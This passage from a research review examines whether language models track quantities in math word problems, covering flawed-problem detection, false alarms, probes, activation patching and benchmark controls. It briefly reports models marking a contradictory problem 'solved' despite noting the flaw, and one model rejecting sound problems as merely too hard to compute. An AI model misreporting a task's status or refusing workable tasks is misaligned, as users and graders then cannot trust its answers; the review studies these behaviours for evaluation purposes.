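- OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra calculated the uplift, reported the conflict and answered "cannot solve".
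- Anthropic's Fable 5.1 noted the conflict, set the gauge reading aside, gave the solution with the end lifted and marked the problem "solved".
- Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.
- Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the reading without questioning it.

Fable 5.1's response corresponds to answering 13 with a note about the 19 shells. Haiku 4.5's corresponds to answering 15.

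GPT-6-Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at solving problems doesn't fully explain the differences. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the flawed problems, even though it solved fewer than Opus 4.8 on a separate set of 25 sound problems (16 against 19).

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 flawed problems. The models stated the flaw in all 12 replies and solved a corrected version in 11, so these replies should not be counted as failures to notice the flaw. Only AI raters classified the replies, but the models' numerical answers also matched the corrected versions.

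Scoring rules differ on whether such a reply passes. The Premise Critique benchmark would pass all 12, because it gives credit for any valid criticism, even if an answer follows. Yang and Wang fail them because software that reads only the status would treat the problem as solved. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), which also looks for signs of solvability inside the model, scores the model's final position and counts any attempt at an answer as treating the problem as solvable.

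The criticism matters more than the status for judging whether a model tracks quantities. If a model calculates 3.49 millimeters of uplift and writes that the gauge reading contradicts this result, it has derived a quantity and compared it with a stated one, regardless of what it does next.

### False alarms on sound problems

A program that rejects every problem detects 100% of contradictions, so a detection rate needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate, the share of sound problems that a model wrongly rejects. Rahman and colleagues used only faulty problems. Li and colleagues also ran the sound originals, but only to compare response lengths. Lin and colleagues report detection rates only for contradictory maps.

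The omission can badly distort the results. In Yang and Wang's test, the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 flawed problems, which looks better than Opus 4.8's 7. But gpt-oss-120b hadn't detected the flaws. It also rejected 14 of the 30 sound versions, and each time it complained only that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, guards against this by marking a refusal wrong unless it addresses the flaw in the question.

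Even a small false-alarm rate matters when flawed problems are rare. Suppose 10 problems in 1,000 contain a contradiction, and a model detects 90% of the contradictions but also flags 5% of the sound problems. It will correctly flag 9 problems and wrongly flag about 50. A developer whose users mostly send sound problems has a good reason to make the model less likely to flag problems.

Measures that make models more critical can also make them worse at solving problems. Yang and Wang replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the models for the type of defect and a reason, but didn't tell them to look for defects. The table compares the two formats in runs from the same period. Sonnet 5 completed only 16 of the pairs in both formats.

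| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Sound problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

The new format added only two false alarms each for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and none for Sonnet 5.5. Most of the lost solutions were therefore not false alarms, so researchers also need to report accuracy on the sound problems.

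The table also shows that these rates can be unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs with the original format, but 12 in this one. The researchers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its behavior varies that much.

Other attempted remedies have had mixed results. When Ma and colleagues told Qwen2.5 7B to approach problems critically, its score on flawed problems rose from 43.6% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on sound ones fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%. Madiraju had a small model label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable problems dropped from 60.8% to 39.2%, and it correctly rejected only 5% of contradictory problems, down from 30%.

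Training models to notice missing premises may do less harm to their accuracy on answerable problems. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) trained two models on questions with missing premises, then tested them on hard, answerable mathematics. With eight tries per problem, the share solved rose from 86.4% to 86.9% for one model and from 76.7% to 77.8% for the other. However, a model gets credit if just one of its eight answers is correct, so these scores can hide it occasionally treating an answerable problem as unanswerable.

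The problems used as controls also have to make sense. Strohmaier and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen problems from SVAMP and judged that 9 made no sense, because information was missing or the situation was impossible. In one answer, GPT-4.1 gave Jill −3 peaches and remarked that this was unusual. If researchers used those 100 problems as controls, a model that correctly objected to only those 9 would be given a false-alarm rate of 9%.

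## Locating the error: intermediate questions, written steps and internal states

In the shell problem, a model that tracks quantities has to calculate that Ben had 17 shells before it can reach the answer, 13. That answer doesn't include the 17, so researchers can look for it by asking the model, checking its written working, or searching the numbers it computes internally.

### Asking about the quantities in between

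A story world model contains the answers to many questions besides the one at the end of the story. In the MathWorld paper, Opedal and colleagues used this to test GPT-3. For each problem, a program picked a container or relation at random and used a template to turn it into a question. GPT-3 then answered this intermediate question and the problem's final question in separate prompts.

| | Intermediate answer right | Intermediate answer wrong |
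|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 46.0% | 25.7% |
| Final answer wrong | 11.0% | 17.3% |

GPT-3 got the final answer right on 71.7% of the problems, which included 46.0% where it also got the intermediate answer right and 25.7% where it didn't. So on more than a third of the problems it had apparently solved, it was wrong about another quantity in the same story. Opedal and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-3 relied on heuristics.

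They conceded that the templates may explain some of the result, because a generated question can be awkward to read. It can also be ambiguous. In the shell problem, "How many shells does Ben have?" has two defensible answers, 17 and 13, unless the question specifies the moment. Some of the intermediate questions also asked for numbers that the story states outright. A wrong answer to one of those points to a problem with the question more than with tracking.

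In another experiment, they inserted two generated questions, with their answers, directly after the sentences the questions were about. When the prompt also contained one example problem, this raised GPT-3's accuracy on final questions from 70.8% to 78.6%. GPT-3 evidently made some use of the generated questions, but it may have benefited mainly from the answers, so the result is not decisive.

Ordinary unreliability would also produce some mismatches. If the two answers were independent, GPT-3 would have got both right on about 41% of problems (71.7% of 57.0%), and it actually did so on 46.0%. This link is weaker than one would expect if GPT-3 had used a single accurate representation of each story for both answers. A correct intermediate answer wouldn't have proved much either, because the questions came in separate prompts and GPT-3 could have worked out the 17 only when asked for it.

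A simple way to avoid the awkward templates is to stop the story early. After "Ana has 12 shells. Ben has 5 more shells than Ana", the natural question is how many Ben has (17). In *PragWorld*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) similarly took 15 conversations about who left which fruit in which room, stopped each at several points, and asked yes-or-no questions about the situation so far. GPT-3.5 got 86% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 85%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, scored 52% by answering "yes" to nearly everything.

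Most of PragWorld tests how models handle small edits to the conversations, such as swapping two objects, changing a quantity or replacing "and" with "or". Its main measure, robust accuracy, gives credit only if a model answers correctly for a conversation and every edited version of it. On the hand-written conversations, the ten models scored between 14% and 49%.

Robust accuracy is a strict measure, so a low score can overstate a model's fragility. The reported percentages imply about five questions for each original conversation, counting its edited versions. A model with an independent 73% chance on each question would get all five right only 21% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B answered 74% of the original questions and 72% of the edited ones correctly, so the edits barely lowered its accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 49%, well above 21%, because it did well on every version of some conversations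 and badly on every version of others.

### What kind of mistake was it?

When a model writes out its working, the steps often explain a wrong answer. The table shows five kinds of error on the shell problem. For the fourth, the story also includes Ben's 6 marbles.

| Error | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation | Ben has 12 − 5 = 7 shells, and 7 − 4 = 3 | 3 |
| Wrong owner | Ana has 12 + 4 = 16 shells | 16 |
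| Stale quantity | Ben has 12 + 5 = 17 shells | 17 |
| Unneeded number used | Ben has 12 + 5 + 6 − 4 = 19 shells | 19 |
| Arithmetic slip | Ben has 12 + 5 = 18 shells, and 18 − 4 = 14 | 14 |

An arithmetic slip is not evidence against tracking, since every relation in the working is right. Giving the wrong child's amount is only slightly stronger evidence if the working tracks both children's amounts correctly. Adding the unneeded marbles is much stronger evidence, because a solver that tracks what each number counts should not add marbles to shells. A wrong relation suggests the cue rule only when it matches a misleading word. The cue word in this problem is "more", so the rule can't explain the 7.

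A stale quantity, one left at its old value after it should have changed, is the most direct sign of a failure to track, but the answer 17 could also come from a model that skipped the sentence about the gift. If the written steps show that Ana now has 16 and Ben has 17, the model processed that sentence but updated only one child's total.

Errors are hard to classify automatically. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on sorting errors into nine categories, including calculation errors, counting errors and wrong values taken from the text. The models sometimes gave the same solution different labels on repeated runs. They were much better at explaining an error when they were told that the solution was wrong and given the correct answer. For stories built from a world model, a program could do part of the classification,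 because it could check that 16 and 17 are quantities in the graph and 14 isn't.

Some errors happen after the reasoning is complete. In about 6.3% of the solutions that *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzed, the model reached the right conclusion but copied it incorrectly into the final answer. Many of the problems in that analysis needed theorems or figures, so the rate for simple word problems could be quite different.

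Researchers can also separate arithmetic from the choice of relations without reading a model's written steps. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked models for an expression instead of a number. For the shell problem, that would be 12 + 5 − 4. In another version they replaced the numbers with letters, and in a third they gave the model the finished expression and asked only for its value. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with and without written steps. The table gives the average improvement from written steps for four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

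| Task | Improvement from written steps |
|---|---|
| Solve the original problem | 62.8 points |
| Calculate a given expression | 58.7 points |
| Write an expression with numbers | 17.6 points |
| Write an expression with letters | 6.7 points |

Without written steps, these models mostly failed because they couldn't do several calculations at once. This supports the suspicion that arithmetic accounts for much of the apparent fragility in Stolfo and colleagues' tests, where models had to answer immediately. It doesn't show that the models tracked quantities, because a model following the cue rule could also write 12 + 5 − 4. The comparison also slightly favors the expression tasks, because an expression is itself written working, and the model can look back at "12 + 5" while it decides what comes next.

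### Changing the written steps

If a model relies on its written steps, putting a mistake into them should change its answer. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested this on 13 models with GSM8K problems. They gave each model a problem and the beginning of a solution, either intact or altered in one of five ways, and had it finish the solution. They tested each alteration on 100 problems.

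| Alteration | Average accuracy, intact → altered | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| One equation has a wrong result | 96.4% → 78.4% | Ministral 3B, 80% → 22% |
| A quantity appears in a different unit | 94.8% → 86.2% | Ministral 3B, 83% → 50% |
| A false equation, credited to the problem's author | 96.4% → 93.5% | Llama 3.1 8B, 90% → 73% |
| Steps are missing | 95.2% → 93.0% | Ministral 3B, 78% → 63% |
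| Irrelevant remarks between the steps | 97.8% → 97.4% | Ministral 3B, 99% → 93% |

Wrong equations lowered scores by far the most, mainly for small models. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39% and GPT-4o mini from 98% to 73%, while GPT-5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher with the error than without it.

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets three times as many from Shane, and then gives half of his buttons to Sam. The altered solution contained the false sum 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o mini took half of 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. The model did the remaining step correctly using the wrong total it was given, which is reasonable when asked to finish someone's solution. The error is therefore little evidence about whether the model was pattern matching.

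Gemini 3 Flash labeled a similar error a typo and recalculated. That is better evidence of tracking, because the model had to compare the written value with the story. A correct final answer without such a remark is more ambiguous, because a model that had memorized the answer in training could ignore the bad equation.

One unusual failure involved a false equation attributed to the problem's author. In the problem, a person does 30 squats and plans to add 5 each day. The supplied working correctly reached 45, followed by the claim that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B answered 60 because it reinterpreted the story so that the daily increase itself grew by 5, rather than adopting the false sum.

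Answers with changed units are harder to score. For a problem about washing windows, GPT-4o mini calculated 160 minutes and converted it to 9,600 seconds. The question asked for minutes, so the answer was wrong, but the model had tracked the time correctly. Other problems ask only how long something takes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many questions don't name a unit, so some of these "errors" are matters of convention.

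The researchers wrote all of these steps, so the results show that a model can be influenced by steps it reads. They don't show that the steps it writes itself produce its answers. A model may reach an answer early and then write the kind of solution that usually goes with it. It may also do a step without writing it down, as Llama 3.1 8B seems to have done in Opedal and colleagues' parrot problems, where it left out some necessary statements.

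The test with missing steps may not reveal such hidden calculation. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal cut the solution short and ended it with "Therefore, the answer is:", and most large models still answered correctly. They suggest that larger models reason better implicitly. But in the example they print, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the missing steps instead of answering at once. To find out what a model calculates without writing, researchers have to examine its internal states.

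### Probes and patching

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. The list for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. Because the model uses earlier tokens to compute the lists for later ones, the hidden state at the last word of the shell problem could contain information about the whole story.

A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to recover some fact from hidden states. To look for Ben's 17 shells, they would run a model on thousands of shell stories with different numbers, save the hidden state at the same point in each, and train the probe on most of them. Then they would see whether it predicts Ben's first total in the remaining stories. For a yes-or-no fact, the probe usually has this form:

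```
p = sigmoid(w · h + b)
```

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a probability. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it can't solve the problem by itself. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that if such a probe succeeds, the information is present in an easily accessible form.

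Activation patching tests what a hidden state does. Researchers run the model on two similar problems, copy a hidden state from the first run into the second, and see whether the second answer changes. Cheng and colleagues used pairs like one in which someone has 5 of something and buys 3 more, and one in which the person eats 3. The answers are 8 and 2. They measured the effect of each patch with this formula:

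```
effect = (patched − unpatched) / (clean − unpatched)
```

Each term is the model's preference for 8 over 2. "Clean" refers to the run with "buys", and "unpatched" and "patched" refer to the run with "eats" before and after the patch. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the preference, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for 8.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, information about the operation reached the last token around layers 13 and 14. The numbers arrived in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began around layer 18. When Cheng and colleagues took an internal state from a problem written with letters, x − y, and put it into a problem that called for 5 + 3, the model computed 5 − 3. The model therefore seems to select an operation first and then apply it to the numbers, all before writing anything.

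The cue rule could also produce this result, because it too chooses an operation first. "Buys" suggests adding and "eats" suggests subtracting, so a model could get the operation from the verb alone. A better pair of problems would both use "gives" and differ only in whether the question is about the giver or the receiver.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes patching a hidden state from the middle of a written solution into a run in which the model has to answer immediately. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a related experiment in which an average of 17% of such states produced the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% in Qwen2.5 7B. A single state can therefore hold enough information to finish a problem, though most don't. The averages don't show how early in the working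 this happens, and states close to the end may contain the answer that the model is about to write.

### Small models trained on invented problems

The most thorough search for tracked quantities is in *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers generated a dataset called iGSM and trained small models on it from scratch. The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a newer way of encoding word positions. Because the models were trained on no other text, the researchers knew exactly which problems the training data contained.

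The problems describe, in shuffled order, quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom and the number of classrooms in each school. To keep the arithmetic easy, all numbers wrap around after 22, as hours do on a clock. The team tested the models on problems whose solution structures did not appear in training. The models solved 99% of problems like those in training. They also solved most of the longer problems, which had up to 32 operations, although the training problems had at most 21.

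The models almost never calculated anything they didn't need, unlike the Llama model that wandered off to count keys and crayons. Their training solutions contained only necessary steps, so this is the style they learned. But to write such a solution, a model has to identify the necessary quantities in advance. Ye and colleagues therefore used probes to test for six kinds of information:

- whether a quantity is needed for the answer
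- whether one quantity depends on another
- whether the model has already calculated a quantity
- the quantity's value
- whether the model could calculate it next
- whether it is both needed and ready to calculate

The probes did well on all six, and much better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network. At the end of the question, before the first written step, the probes identified which quantities were needed with about 95% accuracy on the longest problems and over 99% on problems within the training range. Before they reached the question, the models had also worked out which quantities depended on which, including ones the answer didn't need, which a pure search backward from the question wouldn't do.

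Some of the models' mistakes could be detected before the models wrote them down. When the researchers replaced a problem's question with a new one, the models sometimes calculated a quantity they didn't need. When the question came after the story, the probe had already misclassified 51% to 83% of these quantities as needed, compared with an error rate of about 4% to 10% over all quantities in the same problems. So the unneeded calculations often began as planning errors, which the written steps accurately reflected.

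This is some of the best evidence that a language model can represent the structure of a story problem. However, to ask about a particular quantity, the researchers added its name after the text and trained a small adjustment to the model's input along with the probe. The model might therefore have worked out part of the answer only when it processed the name. The study also didn't test whether altering the hidden states changed the solutions. Ye and colleagues don't claim that their results apply directly to models like GPT-4, which learn from far messier text.

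### Finding the layer where an answer goes wrong

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked for the source of errors inside ordinary models. They made 677 pairs of problems from GSM8K by changing the names or rewriting numbers, such as "$5" as "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original and failed the edited version. For 60 flips per model, they copied hidden states from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. They also switched off the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately.

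| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Restored by patching | Restored by switching off a feed-forward part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

The flip rates should be compared with what chance would produce. If a solver has an independent probability p of getting each version right, it will go from right to wrong in p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is at most 25%. The rates for new names are within or close to that limit, so they could be mostly noise, and the team didn't count how many answers went from wrong to right. The rates for number formats are well above the limit, so something about the new format did hurt these models' performance, whether they misread the numbers or wrote their answers differently.

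Han and colleagues conclude that errors are localized in Llama and spread out in the other two models. Other explanations are hard to rule out, because switching off part of a layer, which supplies no correct information, restored slightly more of Llama's answers than patching did (last column).

Llama may have been nearly undecided on many of the flipped answers, so that almost any disturbance could flip them back, and trying 32 layers gave each answer 32 chances to do so. A useful control would apply the same changes to problems that Llama solves and count how many it then gets wrong. When the team tried to repair the models permanently, the best method fixed only 12.2% of Llama's flips.

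Vashistha and colleagues also switched off feed-forward parts in Phi-3.5, a small model. Accuracy on PragWorld fell when they did this in layers 2, 9 and 16, and rose when they did it in seven other layers. They call those seven layers harmful and suggest that they encode shortcuts. But Phi-3.5 did better on questions whose answer was "no" (86%) than on those whose answer was "yes" (66%), so switching off a layer that merely pushes the model toward "no" could also raise its score.

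### Stories that don't hold together

Sometimes a problem is detectable in a model's internal states but not in its answers. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from psychology experiments. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but she is a strict vegetarian in one and doesn't care about her diet in the other. The table shows how accurately three methods separated the incoherent stories from the coherent ones. Guessing would score 50%.

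| Model | Probe at the key sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Model's own coherence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 74% |

The last two are reasoning models, and they rated the stories no better than the other models did. On a scale of 1 to 7, Qwen2.5 7B rated the coherent stories 6.63 on average and the incoherent ones 6.61.

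The comparison favors the probes because researchers trained them on labeled stories and applied them to the relevant sentence, while the models had to find the conflict themselves. Still, the gap resembles the results on contradictory math problems, where a model may calculate that something is wrong but answer as if the problem were consistent.

It is less clear whether the probes detected incoherence, because a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is also surprising. de Langis and colleagues tested this with stories in which a friend had mistakenly believed that Mary was a vegetarian, so her order made sense. Probes separated these from the incoherent stories with only 41% to 64% accuracy. The researchers suspect that the models represent unexpectedness more than incoherence.

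That explanation doesn't fit perfectly. If the probes detected surprise, they should easily separate the stories about the mistaken friend from the ordinary coherent ones, in which the order is no surprise, but they scored 43% to 54% on that comparison. The models' states for the mistaken-friend stories may lie between those for the other two kinds, but 25 stories of each kind are too few to tell.

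The same doubt would apply to a probe for the contradiction created by Ben's 19 shells. It might detect that 17 and 19 conflict, or only that the problem states a quantity twice, which is rare in story problems.

### Readable but not used

Even if a probe finds Ben's 17 in a model's hidden states, the model may not use it to get 13. The states contain information about the 12 and the 5, and a probe can sometimes combine these into a sum the model never calculated. Or the model may calculate the sum but reach its answer another way.

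Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a clear case. They trained small networks to find a digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the digit's position. The answer is

```
floor(N / B^D) mod B
```

The networks were right 99.83% of the time, and probes recovered N / B^D almost perfectly from the states at the token for D, which suggested that the networks followed the formula. The researchers then replaced the information passing from this token to the answer with information from a different problem. If that information had included N / B^D, changing N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. Changing D switched the answer to the other problem's 99.84% of the time. So only D passed from the token to the answer, even though probes could recover the quotient at that token. Probes could also recover some of the intermediate quantities quite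 well from untrained networks.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that solve Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many features of the puzzles, but removing those features often did no more harm than removing random ones.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) reports the closest test to the shell problem. Its problems have the form a + b − c, like 12 + 5 − 4. For example, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. The model, Ouro-1.4B, had to answer without writing any steps. Just before it wrote the answer's last digit, its internal states contained information about a + b that separate copies of a and b couldn't explain.

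Shalev Merin then replaced this information with the corresponding information from another problem. The answer changed to match in only about 2% to 4% of pairs, compared with about 90% when the replaced information was about the answer itself. Shalev Merin calls it unresolved whether the model uses a + b, because the signal was faint and the test might have missed a weak effect. More fundamentally, the probe result is ambiguous, because a probe can recover a + b by adding c back to the answer if the model has already found it.

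A failed probe is just as hard to interpret. Shalev Merin changed a single digit in a question, compared the resulting states, and found that information about the digit was still present at the end of the prompt. Ordinary probes hardly detected it, scoring below 30% in most of the states tested, compared with 10% for guessing. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) likewise warns that a representation can affect behavior even if the probe researchers try can't read it.

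Patching has a similar problem, since a patch may change nothing because the patch itself is faulty. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a model toward a different answer just as it was about to respond. The answer changed in none of 400 cases. The method should have worked at that point, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the result.

A model can also use a value at one position in the prompt but not at another where the value is still readable. Shalev Merin had Qwen2.5 7B name the capital of the country where a given city is located, so the model needed the country but never wrote it. Patching in a city from another country at the city's name changed the answer to that country's capital in over 80% of prompts. The country was readable at the end of the prompt with at least 92% accuracy from layer 12 on, but patching there had no effect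 through layer 20.

The same model seems to handle arithmetic differently. Shalev Merin gave it pairs of equations such as A = 4 + B and B = 3 + 2, and asked for A without written steps. If the model computed B = 5 and carried it forward, replacing all the states between the equation for B and the token just before the answer should change the answer to match. This happened in at most 0.3% of pairs, compared with about 90% when the state at one of the original numbers was replaced. The model apparently retrieved the 4, 3 and 2 and combined them near the end.

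If the model treats stories the same way, it could answer that Ben has 13 shells without representing his 17 as a separate total. It would then be neither tracking quantities, in the sense of updating them as events occur, nor following the cue rule. The experiment tested one model on single-digit equations, and Shalev Merin notes that a memorized table of such sums could produce the same result.

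## Controls, statistics and what may be inferred

Researchers can't look inside most commercial models, so their main evidence is usually a drop in accuracy after they edit a problem's story. Pattern matching is only one possible cause of a drop. The table lists the main rival explanations and a control for each.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The arithmetic got harder | Give the model the bare equations, or have a program do the calculations |
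| The model had memorized the original problems | Write new problems of matched difficulty |
| The prompt suits one version better | Repeat the test with other prompts |
| The grading program misreads answers | Have people read the answers |
| The answer key is wrong or the question unclear | Have people check the problems that models miss |
| The story got longer | Compare it with an equally long story that lacks the feature under test |
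| The edited problem is harder for anyone | Give both versions to people |
| Answers vary from run to run | Run the original problems twice |

### Harder arithmetic

If an edit changes a problem's arithmetic from 12 + 5 − 4 to 487 + 296 − 158, a model may follow the story as well as before and still get more answers wrong. The simplest control is to give the model the bare expressions from both versions. If accuracy falls as much on the expressions as on the stories, the drop is not evidence about how the model handles stories.

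Cheng and colleagues found that models mostly failed at the arithmetic when they had to answer without written steps. They suggest that drops on edited problems in other studies may have the same cause. But the models also made errors when no arithmetic was needed. With letters in place of numbers, Llama 3 8B wrote a correct expression for only 45.7% of GSM8K problems, and Qwen2.5 32B for 76.8%.

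A program can also do the arithmetic. Chung and Toshniwal (2026), in *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to respond to GSM8K problems with a chain of equations and no words. They scored the model's own final answer and, separately, the answer a program computed from the equations. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K and then on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in the problems.

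| Form of the equations | Model calculates | Program calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, as in 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 | 67.9 → 63.7 | 67.6 → 65.7 |
| Labels, as in v0 − v1 − v2 = v3 | 52.5 → 46.7 | 58.9 → 57.8 |
| Descriptive names, as in "eggs laid per day" | 66.4 → 62.5 | 60.5 → 64.0 |

Chung and Toshniwal conclude that finding the right equations is the main difficulty, and point out that the program's accuracy often matched or exceeded the model's own. This seems right for the errors as a whole, since about a third or more of the GSM8K answers were still wrong when the program did the arithmetic. But the drop in accuracy between the two tests shrinks when the program does the arithmetic, from 4.2 points to 1.9 in the first row and from 5.8 to 1.1 in the second, and in the third it becomes a gain. So most of this model's errors may come from wrong equations, even though much of the *extra* error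 on new numbers comes from arithmetic. The evidence is from one model, and the program's low score of 60.5% in the last row suggests that evaluating the equations introduced some errors.

### Problems the model can't have seen

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tests for memorization with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The team at Scale AI had people write the problems without using language models, and kept the set private.

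The new GSM1k problems are a fair control only if they are as hard as the GSM8K problems. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then tested both sets on people. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Nineteen others tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of each set of five, and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because one of them, GPT-2 XL, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

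The table lists percent accuracy on GSM8K, then on GSM1k. The standard prompt has five worked examples from GSM8K, while the alternative has eight from elsewhere and uses a different wording for the final answer.

| Model | Standard prompt | Alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 → 35.7 | 42.6 → 36.8 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 → 50.4 | 55.2 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 → 69.0 | 77.4 → 75.1 |
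| GPT-4o | 93.1 → 92.9 | 91.3 → 92.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 → 82.4 | 83.0 → 83.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | 18.7 → 21.7 | 76.0 → 69.6 |

The largest drop with the standard prompt was 8 points, and the best models of 2024 barely dropped. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test problems tended to have larger drops (rank correlation 0.36), which suggests that some had partly memorized the test. Zhang and colleagues doubt that leaked problems are the full explanation. The Llemma models hardly dropped, although their developers acknowledged that they had seen a few GSM8K problems in training. One of the largest drops came from a model that assigned the test a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores solution steps, which may have passed on what correct GSM8K solutions look like.

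Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved half of the problems it could not have seen, so it wasn't simply recalling answers. This does not show that it tracked quantities, because GSM1k's writers worked from GSM8K examples and imitated their style, so a surface cue that works on one set will probably work on the other. GSM1k controls for memory of particular problems, but an edit such as asking about Ana is still necessary to expose the cue rule. Scale AI promised to publish the problems by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, and GSM1k may not control for memory in those models.

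### Prompts, grading and answer keys

DeepSeekMath's score on GSM8K rose from 19% to 76% when the prompt changed. With the standard prompt, it seemed to do slightly better on new problems than on GSM8K, but with the alternative prompt it did 6 points worse. The 19% score mostly reflects something other than math ability, perhaps the format of the model's answers, since the grading program marked answers wrong if they were in an unexpected format.

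The grading program took the last number in a response as the answer. It missed correct answers when a model followed them with a remark containing another number, and it sometimes rejected "24.0" when the key said 24. When people read the responses instead, Claude 3 Opus's score on GSM1k rose from 82.5% to 95.2%, and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 74.4% to 93.3%. The differences between GSM8K and GSM1k scores changed much less, because the program misgraded answers to both sets at similar rates.

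An edit can make grading errors more common on the edited problems than on the originals. If the shell problem also mentions Ben's 6 marbles, the model may finish with "Ben has 13 shells, and he also has 6 marbles", and the program would record the answer as 6 instead of 13. *ArithmAttack* (2025), which adds noise to math problems, reports how often its grading script failed to extract each model's answer. Any study that relies on a drop in accuracy should report this failure rate separately for the original and edited problems.

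The answer key can be wrong too. *KisMATH* (2025) examined disagreements between OpenAI's o3 and the key on 1,000 randomly chosen GSM8K test problems, and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions. Scores above about 98% or 99% are therefore not meaningful. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues on irrelevant sentences, o3 scored 97.4%, so most of its apparent errors could have been faults in the test.

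Even careful checking leaves some doubtful cases. In one GSM1k problem, Janet wants to finish 20 albums by the end of the week. It is Thursday, she has just finished her twelfth, and the question is how many she needs to hear per day to finish by Saturday. The answer key gives 4, which assumes that the rest of Thursday doesn't count.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that bad labels and bad questions caused most of the errors on many benchmarks that models had supposedly mastered. Nearly every model still made some genuine mistakes on nearly every cleaned benchmark, except for a few very simple math sets. Comparing each problem with its edited version cancels out faults that both share, but not faults that the edit introduces, such as an added clause that changes the answer.

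### Would people do worse too?

A drop in accuracy on edited problems is evidence against quantity tracking only if the edits would not also make the problems harder for a solver that tracks quantities. People are the obvious comparison, and psychologists have tested how irrelevant story content affects adults.

Mattarella-Micke and Beilock reported in 2010 that certain irrelevant numbers could cause multiplication errors. In one of their problems, an architect picks up 16 sketches and then rides an elevator up 7 floors of 9 feet each. The answer is 63, but 16 is the sum of 7 and 9. In other versions, she sets the sketches aside, or there are 15 of them. Participants made more mistakes when the irrelevant number was the sum of the two factors and the story connected it with the main character.

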